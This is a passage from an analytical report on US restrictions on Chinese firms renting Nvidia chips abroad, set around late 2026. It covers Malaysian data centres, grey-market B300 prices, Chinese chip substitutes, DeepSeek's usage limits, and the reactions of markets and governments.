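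These two figures imply that US cloud companies account for about 28% of Malaysia's planned capacity, since 36% of 28% is 10%. Chinese-linked capacity is more than 45% of what is already running there. If the US share of running capacity is similar to its share of planned capacity, American companies would have to take more than two and a half times as much space as they do now to replace all the Chinese tenants. Trump's plan would push them to take less, although its details are not final.

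Owners that already have American tenants probably have the best chance of filling their space, because an existing customer knows the building and may want to expand. A large site with its power connected should also be easier to fill than a small one. Zdata would find it harder, because an American company might not want to put its servers in a Chinese-owned building, particularly while Washington is investigating how chips reach China. Faisal notes that if a data centre won't disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that a chip seller knows of a forbidden use. Tenants there may therefore be unable to buy chips.

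The exposure of DayOne and Bridge is harder to judge. They have the size that American cloud companies want, but ByteDance may still hold the leases on much of their space. They could not offer that space to Microsoft until ByteDance gave it up, and they have little reason to ask ByteDance to leave while it keeps paying rent. Halls still under construction are a greater problem, because a tenant may be able to withdraw before its rent begins.

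Some owners may not need American tenants. Mustaffa's industry sources expect data centres with broader services to suffer less, since Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping. A Chinese tenant could keep its space for those services, or eventually fill it with Chinese chips. Other owners will apply for licences. Singtel, a telecoms company listed in Singapore, said it would work with Singapore's government to obtain the clearance and licences it needs, according to The Business Times.

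Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left Johor. He thought a project might struggle to raise money if most of its customers were Chinese or it couldn't show how it would follow the US rule.

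## How are Chinese AI companies replacing the capacity?

By early December 2026, no Chinese AI company had shown that it could replace the Nvidia chips it rents abroad. Most of those chips were probably still running, because the US rule gives existing services until 17 February 2027. In China, companies were adding Chinese chips, which can run models for users but are less efficient than Nvidia's at training large models.

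The remote access rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Some of the alternatives don't involve foreign data centres, and the rule mostly doesn't affect them.

| Option | Does the remote access rule apply? | Reported since 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing rentals | Yes, after 17 February 2027 | No cancelled leases |
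| Renting under a licence | Yes | No licences granted |
| Building data centres abroad | Yes | No new projects |
| Buying permitted Nvidia cards | No | A shortage of cards |
| Buying on the grey market | No, but older rules forbid it | Higher asking prices, no named buyers |
| Using Chinese chips | Only indirectly | Tencent is adding capacity |
| Getting more from less computing | No | DeepSeek limits its free users |

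### Keeping the chips they already rent

A Chinese company with an existing lease can keep renting. This adds no cost or delay and could in principle preserve nearly all of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, but only until February.

The grace period depends on the computing power a data centre was already providing on 19 November, not on the contract date. A company that rushed to sign a lease the week before may have gained nothing if the servers were not yet installed.

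Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said on 18 November that the company had not yet seen the chip restrictions hurt its cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). The US rule had not yet taken effect, so there had been little time for any harm.

Tencent had also paid for computing power in advance. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates from the company's cash-flow figures that it prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($12.9 billion) in the third quarter. The quarter ended five weeks before the news of the 49% cap, so Tencent wasn't responding to the cap or the rule. It is unclear how much of the money was for capacity abroad. Tencent could lose any money it paid for that capacity if the US refuses a licence and the contract does not provide for a refund.

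In September, Seglsten reported in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (2026), citing the Financial Times, that ByteDance was using restricted chips in Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord, Norway. Norway was nearly added to the countries that need a licence for every shipment. On 11 November, The Information listed seven countries for the coming rule, including Norway and South Africa, according to 아이뉴스24's *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026). The final rule named only five countries and omitted both. Norway's omission helps Nscale's other customers more than it helps ByteDance, because the limit on serving Chinese companies applies in every foreign country.

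Chinese companies could also rent small amounts of capacity from many data centres. Each data centre can provide them with up to 757 H100s without a licence, so renting a million H100-equivalents would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. These would suit only inference, even if that many were available. The rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, but there are no reports of Chinese companies moving their work there since 3 November.

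### Renting under a licence

After February, a Chinese company that wants to keep a large foreign cluster will need somebody to hold a US licence. The chip seller or the data-centre operator normally applies, so the Chinese company has little control over the application.

Singtel has said it will seek the licences it needs, and Aolani is working with regulators on the chips meant for ByteDance. Neither has reported a result. Garcia Herrero lists US approvals for Chinese tenants among the early signs to watch.

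The main cost of a licence is probably the rent an operator loses while waiting for it. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per GPU-hour, a server with eight B300s that stands empty for three months loses about $126,000. An operator might accept that for a customer like ByteDance, but it can't know whether the wait will last three months or a year, or end in a refusal, and it could rent the same server to an American company straight away.

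### Building data centres abroad

ByteDance has the largest known project of this kind. In 2026 Thailand approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) plan to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global. If ByteDance spent a fifth of that on B300 servers at the US list price, it could buy about 72,000 chips. By the US export-control measure, these would equal about 246,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

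But ByteDance can't fill the buildings with B300s without US permission. Three separate requirements stand in its way in Thailand:

- Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.
- Thailand is one of the five countries where all advanced chips now need a licence unless the buyer is American.
- The data centre would give ByteDance far more computing power than the new threshold allows.

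The first and third requirements apply to ByteDance's data centres in Finland, but the second does not. If a Finnish company owned the chips and rented them to ByteDance, only the third would apply, so owning the data centre puts ByteDance in a worse legal position than renting.

The rule's exemption for recommender systems might allow ByteDance to use large numbers of rented chips to recommend TikTok videos. It would not obviously help with chips that ByteDance buys itself, because the exemption applies to the new control on data centres, not the 2023 requirement. Servers without advanced AI chips are unaffected, and TikTok needs many of those too, so the Thai project could still go ahead in some form.

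Chinese companies could also put Chinese chips in their foreign data centres. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects some operators in Southeast Asia to try this, though he says the chips need time to mature. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent already have AI facilities in Thailand where they could install the chips. But sending chips abroad would leave fewer for data centres in China, which are also short of them. *算力出海是终局，token出海是愿景，模型出海是路径* (2026), a September article on the business site Huxiu, argued that new Chinese capacity would go to the home market first.

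### Buying the Nvidia cards that the US permits

Nvidia can sell some weaker cards in China because they stay within the US limits. On 9 November, Downing reported that cards in one such line, the RTX Pro series for workstations, were also running short. These cards can run smaller models, but they generally lack the fast direct links that connect B300s for large training jobs.

The shortage came only six days after the news of the cap and before the US rule. It suggests strong demand, although Nvidia may also prefer to use scarce memory and factory time for chips that earn it more.

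Few of the far more powerful H200s have reached China. The first shipments brought Nvidia less than $890 million in a quarter. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter alone, so buying all of those H200s would have taken only a small part of its budget. The remote access rule doesn't make H200s harder to import, but it doesn't relieve the shortage.

### Buying on the grey market

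Traders in Shenzhen offer B300s, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. According to Stan, they were asking up to $3.4 million for a server in late November. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) puts this at five to six times the US price.

Some reports, including Downing's, describe the goods as racks, but the prices fit a server with eight GPUs. At the US list price, one B300 in a server costs roughly $69,000, so the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's rack-scale systems would cost about $5 million even outside China. The $600,000 quoted as the foreign price in October would buy only a server. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, an article in the magazine Caijing, also gives its prices per server, and its October figure is close to the $2.8 million that other reports gave for a "rack". The July price and the later ones can therefore be compared:

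| Date in 2026 | Asking price for one B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price (about $550,000) |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 |
| July | About $1 million | 1.8 |
| September | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
| October, in reports on the cap | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |

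Most of the price increase came before the cap. The price more than doubled between July and September, after Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers and while several governments were acting against smuggling. Between October and late November it rose by at most 21%, and probably by less, since $3.4 million is the top of a range. The US rule may have contributed to the increase by pushing some companies from renting to buying.

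These are asking prices, and few of the offers may lead to a sale. 财经杂志 followed one broker who had tried for two months without completing a deal. Chinese AI companies also aren't the only possible customers. According to Stan, one Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

At $7.19 per GPU-hour, $3 million would rent eight B300s abroad for about six years. The rent normally includes electricity and space, which a buyer in China has to pay for separately. A B300 will also be old in six years, so the purchase makes no sense for a company that can rent.

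But that was nearly as true in October, when Chinese companies could still legally rent abroad and a grey-market server cost more than five years' rent. Some buyers may have been unable to find a large enough cluster abroad, or may have had data they could not send out of China. Others may have refused to pay, in which case the highest quotes would overstate what a server was worth.

The grey market is far too expensive to replace the rented capacity. A million H100-equivalents is about 293,000 B300s, or some 36,600 servers. At $3 million per server, they would cost $110 billion, nine times Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter. In August, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot had combined annual revenue of about $2 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Spending all of it on grey-market servers would have bought them about 5,300 chips.

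Investors have given these companies much more money than their customers have. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October, mainly to build computing capacity. The company could afford a few thousand grey-market servers, but it would get far more computing power by spending the same money on Chinese chips or on servers at foreign prices. Grey-market buyers also risk breaking US and Chinese law.

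### Using Chinese chips

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that every Chinese company would probably end up relying on Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that he considered these chips fully adequate for inference but expected the restrictions to slow training. Mitchell added that Tencent was still buying capacity from Chinese suppliers, and that Chinese chips running its efficient Hy4 flash model were producing far more text than the company had expected a year earlier.

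Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 are among the leading Chinese alternatives. Garcia Herrero puts their performance at 55% to 75% below the H100's, so a company would need between 2.2 and 4 of them to replace one H100. To replace a B300, which counts as about 3.4 H100s, it would need roughly 8 to 14.

The gap may be wider in training. The Huxiu (虎嗅网) article *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026) compares what share of their theoretical speed chips reach when developers further train a model with more than a trillion parameters. Huawei's older Ascend 910C reaches 30% to 35%, and the H100 usually reaches 40% to 50%. The rest of the time, the chips are mostly waiting for data or for each other. If the newer Ascend also reaches 30% to 35%, and Garcia Herrero compared theoretical speeds, a company would need 2.5 to 6.7 Chinese chips to match one H100 in training.

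Some developers have nonetheless trained large models on Chinese chips. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 this way, according to 虎嗅网. The same article reports that Zhipu has a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips for inference and serves all online users of its GLM-5.3-Flash model from Chinese chips. Both examples are from September or earlier, so the companies had started switching well before the cap.

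DeepSeek, which has the largest reported plan, intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950-series chips, according to 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026), and its site in Inner Mongolia should open in 2027 or 2028. By Garcia Herrero's figures, 160,000 such chips would equal 40,000 to 72,000 H100s. Chinese companies would need 14 to 25 sites of that size to replace all the capacity they rent abroad.

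| Capacity | Number of chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's inference cluster, running in September | 100,000 | 25,000–45,000 |
| DeepSeek's planned site, due in 2027–28 | 160,000 | 40,000–72,000 |
| Chinese chips needed to replace all foreign rentals | 2.2–4 million | 1 million |

(The first row assumes that Zhipu's chips are as fast as the Ascend 950DT. Older ones would be worth less.)

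Money alone won't produce these chips soon. Garcia Herrero notes that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, has limited capacity, which AI chips must share with chips for phones and cars. Finishing an AI chip also requires high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, and Chinese producers don't have enough of either.

Demand was growing faster than supply even before November. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for AI computing in China was 417% higher than a year earlier and usable supply was 128% higher, according to 虎嗅网. If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would have covered only 44% of demand by that quarter. Chinese chipmakers were reportedly sold out, so a company that loses a foreign lease has to wait for domestic chips.

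The US rule could lengthen that queue. According to Garcia Herrero, foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in China. A Chinese designer that can't get production capacity at SMIC will therefore find it harder to have its chips made elsewhere.

A few AI companies want to design their own chips. 钛媒体's *AI大模型公司，正在集体“造芯”* (2026) relays a Reuters report from July that DeepSeek had been working on an inference chip for about a year. Zhipu was considering one too. Neither project will relieve the shortage in early 2027, and both companies would still need a manufacturer.

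In late November a senior industry insider told Yicai Global that China would build new computing centres with Chinese servers in 2027, even if progress was slower and returns were lower, because no large internet company dared to fall behind. Tencent's plans support this forecast, as the company expects its capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027.

### Getting more from less computing

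Chinese developers can also reduce the computing power that each task needs. 虎嗅网 gives a rough formula:

cost per token ≈ chip cost ÷ (chip performance × software utilisation × model efficiency)

Software utilisation is the share of a chip's speed that a program uses, and model efficiency is how much text a model can handle with a given amount of computation. Suppose a company raises utilisation from 30% to 40% and redesigns its model to need half as much computation per token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). The same chips can then handle 40 ÷ 30 × 2 ≈ 2.7 times as many tokens.

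To replace the capacity, developers can activate only part of a model for each token, store its numbers with fewer bits, or let it skip less important parts of a long conversation. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 scales up about 2.5 times as efficiently overall as Kimi K2 (吕, 2026, *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率*). Zhipu bought a company that makes software for running models on different Chinese chips.

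The US rule does not restrict any of this work, and companies can use better software on every chip they already have. But American companies can use many of the same methods on better chips. Efficiency also tends to grow more slowly than demand. Lau said computing efficiency was doubling every year, while use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash nearly quadrupled in two months on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

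Chinese AI companies can also let foreign companies run Chinese models on the foreign companies' chips. Moonshot lets other companies offer Kimi K3 under licence and asks the larger ones for a share of their revenue, as 虎嗅网 explains. If an American cloud company serves Kimi to its customers, it is probably not providing computing power to Moonshot in the sense of the rule. Moonshot can then earn money abroad without using its scarce chips, but it gets no extra capacity for training. This arrangement also predates the cap.

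### Usage limits and delayed models

On 15 November, people using DeepSeek's free app and website began to report new limits. The company stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days and cut the maximum length of a single message to about 40,000 characters, according to IT之家's *算力承压* (2026). In a notice to users, DeepSeek said the reason was a lack of computing power. 冀 (2026) reports in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* that some people reached a new daily limit in less than two hours. The limits did not apply to developers who pay per use.

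The US rule is an unlikely cause of DeepSeek's limits, which started a day before the rule was announced. DeepSeek could have acted early, since The Information had described the coming rule on 11 November, but it was probably running out of chips because its model had become so popular. V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November, up from 15.8 trillion in the week of 14 September. DeepSeek's service had also gone down repeatedly since October, once for five hours.

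No evidence connects the limits to Nvidia's cap either. The cap exempted existing contracts and had been public for only 12 days. If DeepSeek had lost foreign training capacity, it might have replaced it with domestic chips that had been serving free users, but no one has reported that this happened.

Moonshot's difficulties also began earlier. On 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions for Kimi because demand was close to the limit of its clusters, 吕 reports. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, subscribers complained that they used up their allowances too quickly. One developer calculated that an old subscription had provided 1.94 times as much computing as a new one, according to 虎嗅网. Yet Moonshot cut developer prices at the same time, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. A company that was only short of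 chips would be more likely to raise prices, so K3.1 Pro may be cheaper to run, or Moonshot may be giving up some profit to win developers.

In September, Zhipu told investors that it was no longer severely short of computing power, according to Sina's *国产AI首个！智谱率先确认不缺算力* (2026). Reuters has since reported that scarce overseas capacity was causing problems for the company's next release. These reports can both be true if Zhipu has enough Chinese chips to serve its users but still depends on Nvidia chips overseas for training.

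| Company | Before 3 November | Reported since |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Rented chips in Norway and planned the Thai project | No change in its services |
| Alibaba | Planned to raise HK$80 billion for AI by selling shares | No change in its services |
| Tencent | Prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing | Expects its next model to take longer |
| DeepSeek | Had outages and raised the price of V4 Pro | Limited free users |
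| Moonshot | Stopped new subscriptions in July | Expects longer gaps between models if it loses foreign capacity |
| Zhipu | Ran 100,000 Chinese chips for inference | Had trouble with its next release |
| MiniMax | Began building its own clusters of Chinese chips after relying on rented capacity | No change in its services |

In mid-November, an analysis by the Chinese financial publisher Caixin (财新网), *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), described Chinese developers as releasing new models more slowly and seeking growth by working more on office applications and software that lets models use tools. These products can bring in revenue without another large training run, but they also increase the number of tokens each customer uses.

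Tencent gave the clearest public account of a delay. Lau said on 18 November that Chinese companies had less advanced computing power available, whether they rented it or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might therefore take longer. He did not say how much longer. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) attributes his remarks to an American embargo, which fits the US rule better than Nvidia's cap. Lau had a reason to stress outside obstacles, since Tencent's adjusted net profit had just fallen by 6% while its spending on AI rose, but a company president would not usually tell investors without cause that this spending might produce a new model later than planned.

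## How did investors and governments react?

Investors and governments reacted far more to the US rule than to Nvidia's 49% cap. China's foreign ministry gave the only known official response to the cap, saying it was not aware of the report. Shares in GPU rental firms fell sharply in November, but they had been falling since October, when investors were already worried about the firms' debts and about future spending by the largest technology companies.

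### Nvidia's shares and forecast

Press reports on the cap did not link it to any movement in Nvidia's share price. A small effect would have been hard to detect, since some AI shares had moved by about 10% in a single day the week before. Nvidia had little to lose from the cap while chips were scarce, because if one rental firm gave up a GPU, Nvidia could sell it to another buyer.

Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% on 13 November after opening more than 10% lower, according to The Culled Criterion's *Nvidia's 4.34% Slide Exposes the Remote-Access Export Choke Point* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance. The headline links the fall to the coming US rule, which the press had described on 11 November, but Nvidia had also announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November. His exit is the better explanation, because a rule limiting sales of advanced chips would probably have hurt Nvidia's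 competitors too, and the same article reports that chip shares in general held their gains.

On 17 November, the day after the government announced the rule, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. That quarter ended in late October, so the result does not show the effect of either the cap or the rule.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the financial year that begins in early 2027, from about 70% to about 75%. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, described the past month as "business as usual". She expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply, but said Nvidia was still studying the controls. The higher forecast may therefore not fully account for them.

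### How much could the rule cost Nvidia?

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the US rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. He does not explain how the bank reached these figures. The estimate does not cover Nvidia's 49% cap.

If Nvidia's data-centre revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, it would total about $430 billion, and the loss would be 10% to 14% of that. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, which would make the share smaller.

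The Institute for Progress's projections allow a rough check. Before the rule, the institute expected Chinese companies to rent 1.8 million more H100-equivalents abroad in 2027 than in 2026. By the US export-control measure, a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, and it costs roughly $69,000 as part of a server:

1.8 million ÷ 3.4 ≈ 530,000 B300s

530,000 × $69,000 ≈ $37 billion

Jefferies' range starts somewhat above this figure, and Nvidia would receive less than $37 billion because server makers keep part of the price. The bank may have expected Chinese rentals to grow faster. It may also have counted chips that smugglers would have taken to China, or orders from non-Chinese companies in the five countries where shipments now need a licence.

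Nvidia loses revenue only if nobody else buys the chips. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) divides Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from GPU rental firms and AI developers. At that rate, the largest cloud companies spend about $240 billion a year with Nvidia. They would have to spend 18% to 26% more to offset the whole loss that Jefferies estimates.

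That seems possible while buyers are waiting months for new chips. According to Kerravala, these companies also put Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest line, into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous line. But they may prefer Vera Rubin to the B300s that firms with Chinese customers no longer want. Nvidia would also find it harder to replace lost orders if there is a chip glut in 2027, as some people fear.

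Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks that depending more on the cloud giants will hurt Nvidia in the longer term, because they design their own chips to replace Nvidia's and rental firms do not. His article criticises Nvidia's stricter financing terms for rental firms, but the argument also applies to the cap. If a firm in Johor can't find enough non-Chinese customers, it will buy fewer GPUs, and Nvidia may sell the rest to a company that plans to buy fewer later.

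In the latest quarter, before the cap, the share of data-centre revenue from rental firms and AI developers fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. Their purchases still rose 18%, from about $40 billion to $47.5 billion, but the cloud giants' purchases grew faster.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed business may come back if an operator gets a licence, so this is not a measure of permanent losses. An operator that can't borrow can't buy the chips for its customer, so the figure may also overlap with the loans of up to $11.5 billion that lenders had delayed or questioned by early December, and the two shouldn't be added together.

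### Why did shares in GPU rental firms fall?

Between 13 November and the end of the month, shares in Nebius fell by 26.7% and shares in CoreWeave by 19.9%, according to Faisal. Both are large GPU rental firms listed in New York, though Nebius is based in the Netherlands and CoreWeave in the United States. Faisal mentions the falls in the same sentence as Jefferies' estimate, which makes the rule look like the cause.

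Nothing in these figures points to the cap. They start ten days after the Financial Times reported it, and an investor who wanted to sell because of the report would hardly have waited that long. Both shares had also been falling for weeks:

| Date | News at the time | Reported share movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Unexpected signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet | CoreWeave −11%, Nebius −9% |
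| Month to 6 November | Worries about AI cloud firms, with the cap reported on 3 November | Both lost roughly half their value |
| 13 November | Huang's resignation, announced the day before | Nvidia −4.34% |
| 13 to about 30 November | The US rule, Nvidia's results and Huang's return | Nebius −26.7%, CoreWeave −19.9% |

The 30 October fall came before anyone had reported the cap. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) reported that investors were asking who would pay for the new data centres if the biggest buyers of computing power cut back. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* also described investors' concern about the debts rental firms were taking on.

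Thoelcke (2026) reports in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* that both shares halved. Suppose each share had cost $100 in early October and $50 on 6 November, and then stayed at $50 until 13 November. By the end of November, a Nebius share would have cost about $37 and a CoreWeave share about $40. Roughly four-fifths of each share's total fall would have come by 6 November. Only the last four trading days of the period to 6 November followed the news of the cap.

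The US rule may have contributed to the later falls, but probably not because these two firms lost Chinese customers. No report describes either firm as depending on them. The rule could hurt both firms indirectly if Asian rental firms offer their spare GPUs to American customers at lower prices. But American companies were also putting unused capacity on the market in November, and Nvidia was becoming more selective about which rental firms it supported. It is impossible to tell from a two-week fall how much each of these factors contributed.

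Measuring from 13 November may also miss some of the reaction to the rule. The Information had already reported that the Commerce Department was finishing it, so some investors may have sold earlier. Shares in an Asian company with mostly Chinese customers would be a better test of both measures, but Bridge and DayOne, the two data-centre owners most closely linked to ByteDance, are not listed.

### Washington and the bills in Congress

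No member of Congress or US official is known to have commented on the cap itself. They had little reason to object to Nvidia limiting Chinese access to its chips when the government was about to restrict that access further.

By 25 November, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had told CNBC that the rule was meant to "close off indirect access", Stan reports. He mentioned smuggling through places like Southeast Asia and remote access to data centres in other countries, which correspond to the rule's five-country control and its data-centre control. Greer also presented the rule as closing gaps in existing policy, a description that would make it easier to defend in trade talks with China.

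President Trump was more ambivalent on 16 November, the day the government announced the rule. According to Tang, he called relations with China very good and said of the dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed, "I understand both sides of it." He left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

Congress had been working on remote access well before November. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current Remote Access Security Act in 2025 and told colleagues that controls on physical exports gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions by using the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026, so it is not a response to either the cap or the rule. Senators have proposed other measures, which Tang describes without naming the bills:

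| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on renting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Allow the government to control remote use of a chip like an export | Direct, because it would cover the service itself |
| Senate proposal on licences | Let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China | Little, because rented chips stay outside China |
| Senate proposal on tracking | Ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips | Small, because a chip's location does not show who uses it over the internet |
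| Senate proposal on allies | Press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers | Indirect, because Chinese chips could become scarcer |

The Remote Access Security Act would still matter now that the rule is in force. If an operator keeps serving an old customer with old chips, the government can only threaten it with future export restrictions under the rule, whereas the act would let the government require a licence for the service itself. The act could also cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the rule does not. A law passed by Congress would also be harder to challenge than the rule, which relies on BIS's disputed claim that it merely extends existing controls.

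On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues wrote that they expected more legislation, and named this act and the MATCH Act, which appears to be the proposal on allies. None of the proposals Tang describes would limit the Chinese share of a cloud company's business, so they would not turn Nvidia's cap into law.

### Two very different replies from Beijing

On 3 November a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the cap. She said she was not aware of the report. According to Stan, she also expressed a general hope that businesses of all nationalities would find "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" conditions. This was a mild criticism, since the cap discriminates by customers' nationality, but she did not threaten Nvidia.

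Two weeks later, the reply to the US rule was much harsher. On 17 November another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law outside its territory, and promised "necessary measures" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*).

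The commerce ministry made a more specific threat the same day, saying it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It also asked for talks.

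The tone differed partly because Nvidia had not confirmed the cap, and a foreign ministry rarely threatens a company over an anonymous news report. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, so it may not have minded the cap much. The rule was an official act by another government, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that it came only days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. If Beijing had said nothing, its silence might have looked like acceptance.

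The US rule took effect two days after the warning. The commerce ministry had not named any countermeasure, and on 26 November Stan still described countermeasures only as a threat.

The trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January 2027, nine days before the public comment period on the rule closes and more than five weeks before existing data centres need their licences. If they negotiate an extension, China could ask for a higher threshold or more generous licensing. The United States could change either without withdrawing the rule. Operators with large Chinese customers therefore have a reason to wait until January before ending a lease, although there is no evidence that Washington has offered to change anything.

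### Southeast Asian governments

Malaysia has taken the clearest action, though in response to the US rule rather than Nvidia's cap. By 25 November it had told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule, according to a Financial Times report that Stan summarised.

US law does not oblige Malaysia to enforce the rule, but BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian government also has a large data-centre industry to protect, and even data centres with no Chinese customers would suffer if chip sellers came to distrust the whole country.

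The instruction may be hard for the projects to follow. An owner that only leases out space does not normally know who uses its tenants' servers over the internet. To find out, it would have to ask its tenants for the kind of customer lists that Nvidia now demands from rental firms, and a tenant might refuse because such a list is valuable to competitors.

Malaysia had already taken a similar position. On 13 November its trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Singapore confirmed its own investigation into Megaspeed the same week. Both statements came after news of the cap but before the rule was announced, and both were about Megaspeed rather than the cap.

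Trade statistics help explain why Washington puts pressure on these governments. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia, but China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

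The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much, and they put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which companies can legally sell to China, so the data are not an exact count of smuggled AI chips. SemiAnalysis also sells more detailed versions of such data. Still, the averages are hard to explain without a large number of AI servers. They support the American concern about smuggling but do not cover remote rentals, because rented servers never enter China.

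Singapore seems willing to work within the rule, since Singtel plans to seek its licences together with the government. Neither Thailand nor Indonesia is reported to have given its data centres an instruction like Malaysia's, though both have projects at risk, such as ByteDance's in Thailand and Zankore's in Indonesia.

### What cloud companies have said

Cloud companies criticised the cap only anonymously. An unnamed group in Singapore said the cap would hurt business, a remark that Udinmwen repeated on 7 November. Firms that want more GPUs take a risk if they publicly criticise the supplier that allocates them.

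Companies have been more open about the US rule, but mostly to promise that they will obey it. Singtel and Aolani, which was borrowing to buy GPUs for ByteDance, both said they were working with the authorities. These statements are meant partly for lenders, who want to know whether a project can go ahead, and partly for the officials who will decide on the licences, so they are weak evidence of what the companies think of the rule.

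Nvidia has been cautious too. On 3 November it spoke in favour of selling American technology to more foreign clouds, but later that month it declined to comment to CNBC on the B300s for sale. The company has a strong interest in a generous licensing policy, but after the Megaspeed affair it also needs to show Washington that it takes smuggling seriously, and openly opposing the rule would make that harder.

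Companies that want changes to the new rule can submit comments to BIS until 19 January. Industry groups objected earlier that the Remote Access Security Act would give the government too much power over a cross-border service, and the same objection applies to this rule. A rental firm with an urgent licence application may prefer to let a trade association raise that objection.

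## Do limits on rented chips slow Chinese AI?

Limits on rented chips probably slow the training of large Chinese models, but nobody can yet show by how much. In early December 2026 the US rule was less than three weeks old, and existing rentals could continue until February. All sides based their arguments on projections, experience with older export controls and expectations of Chinese chipmakers.

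### The case for tighter limits

Supporters of tighter limits think Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that computing power was the "single most important input" to winning the AI race, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Export controls achieve much less if a Chinese company can use the same chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

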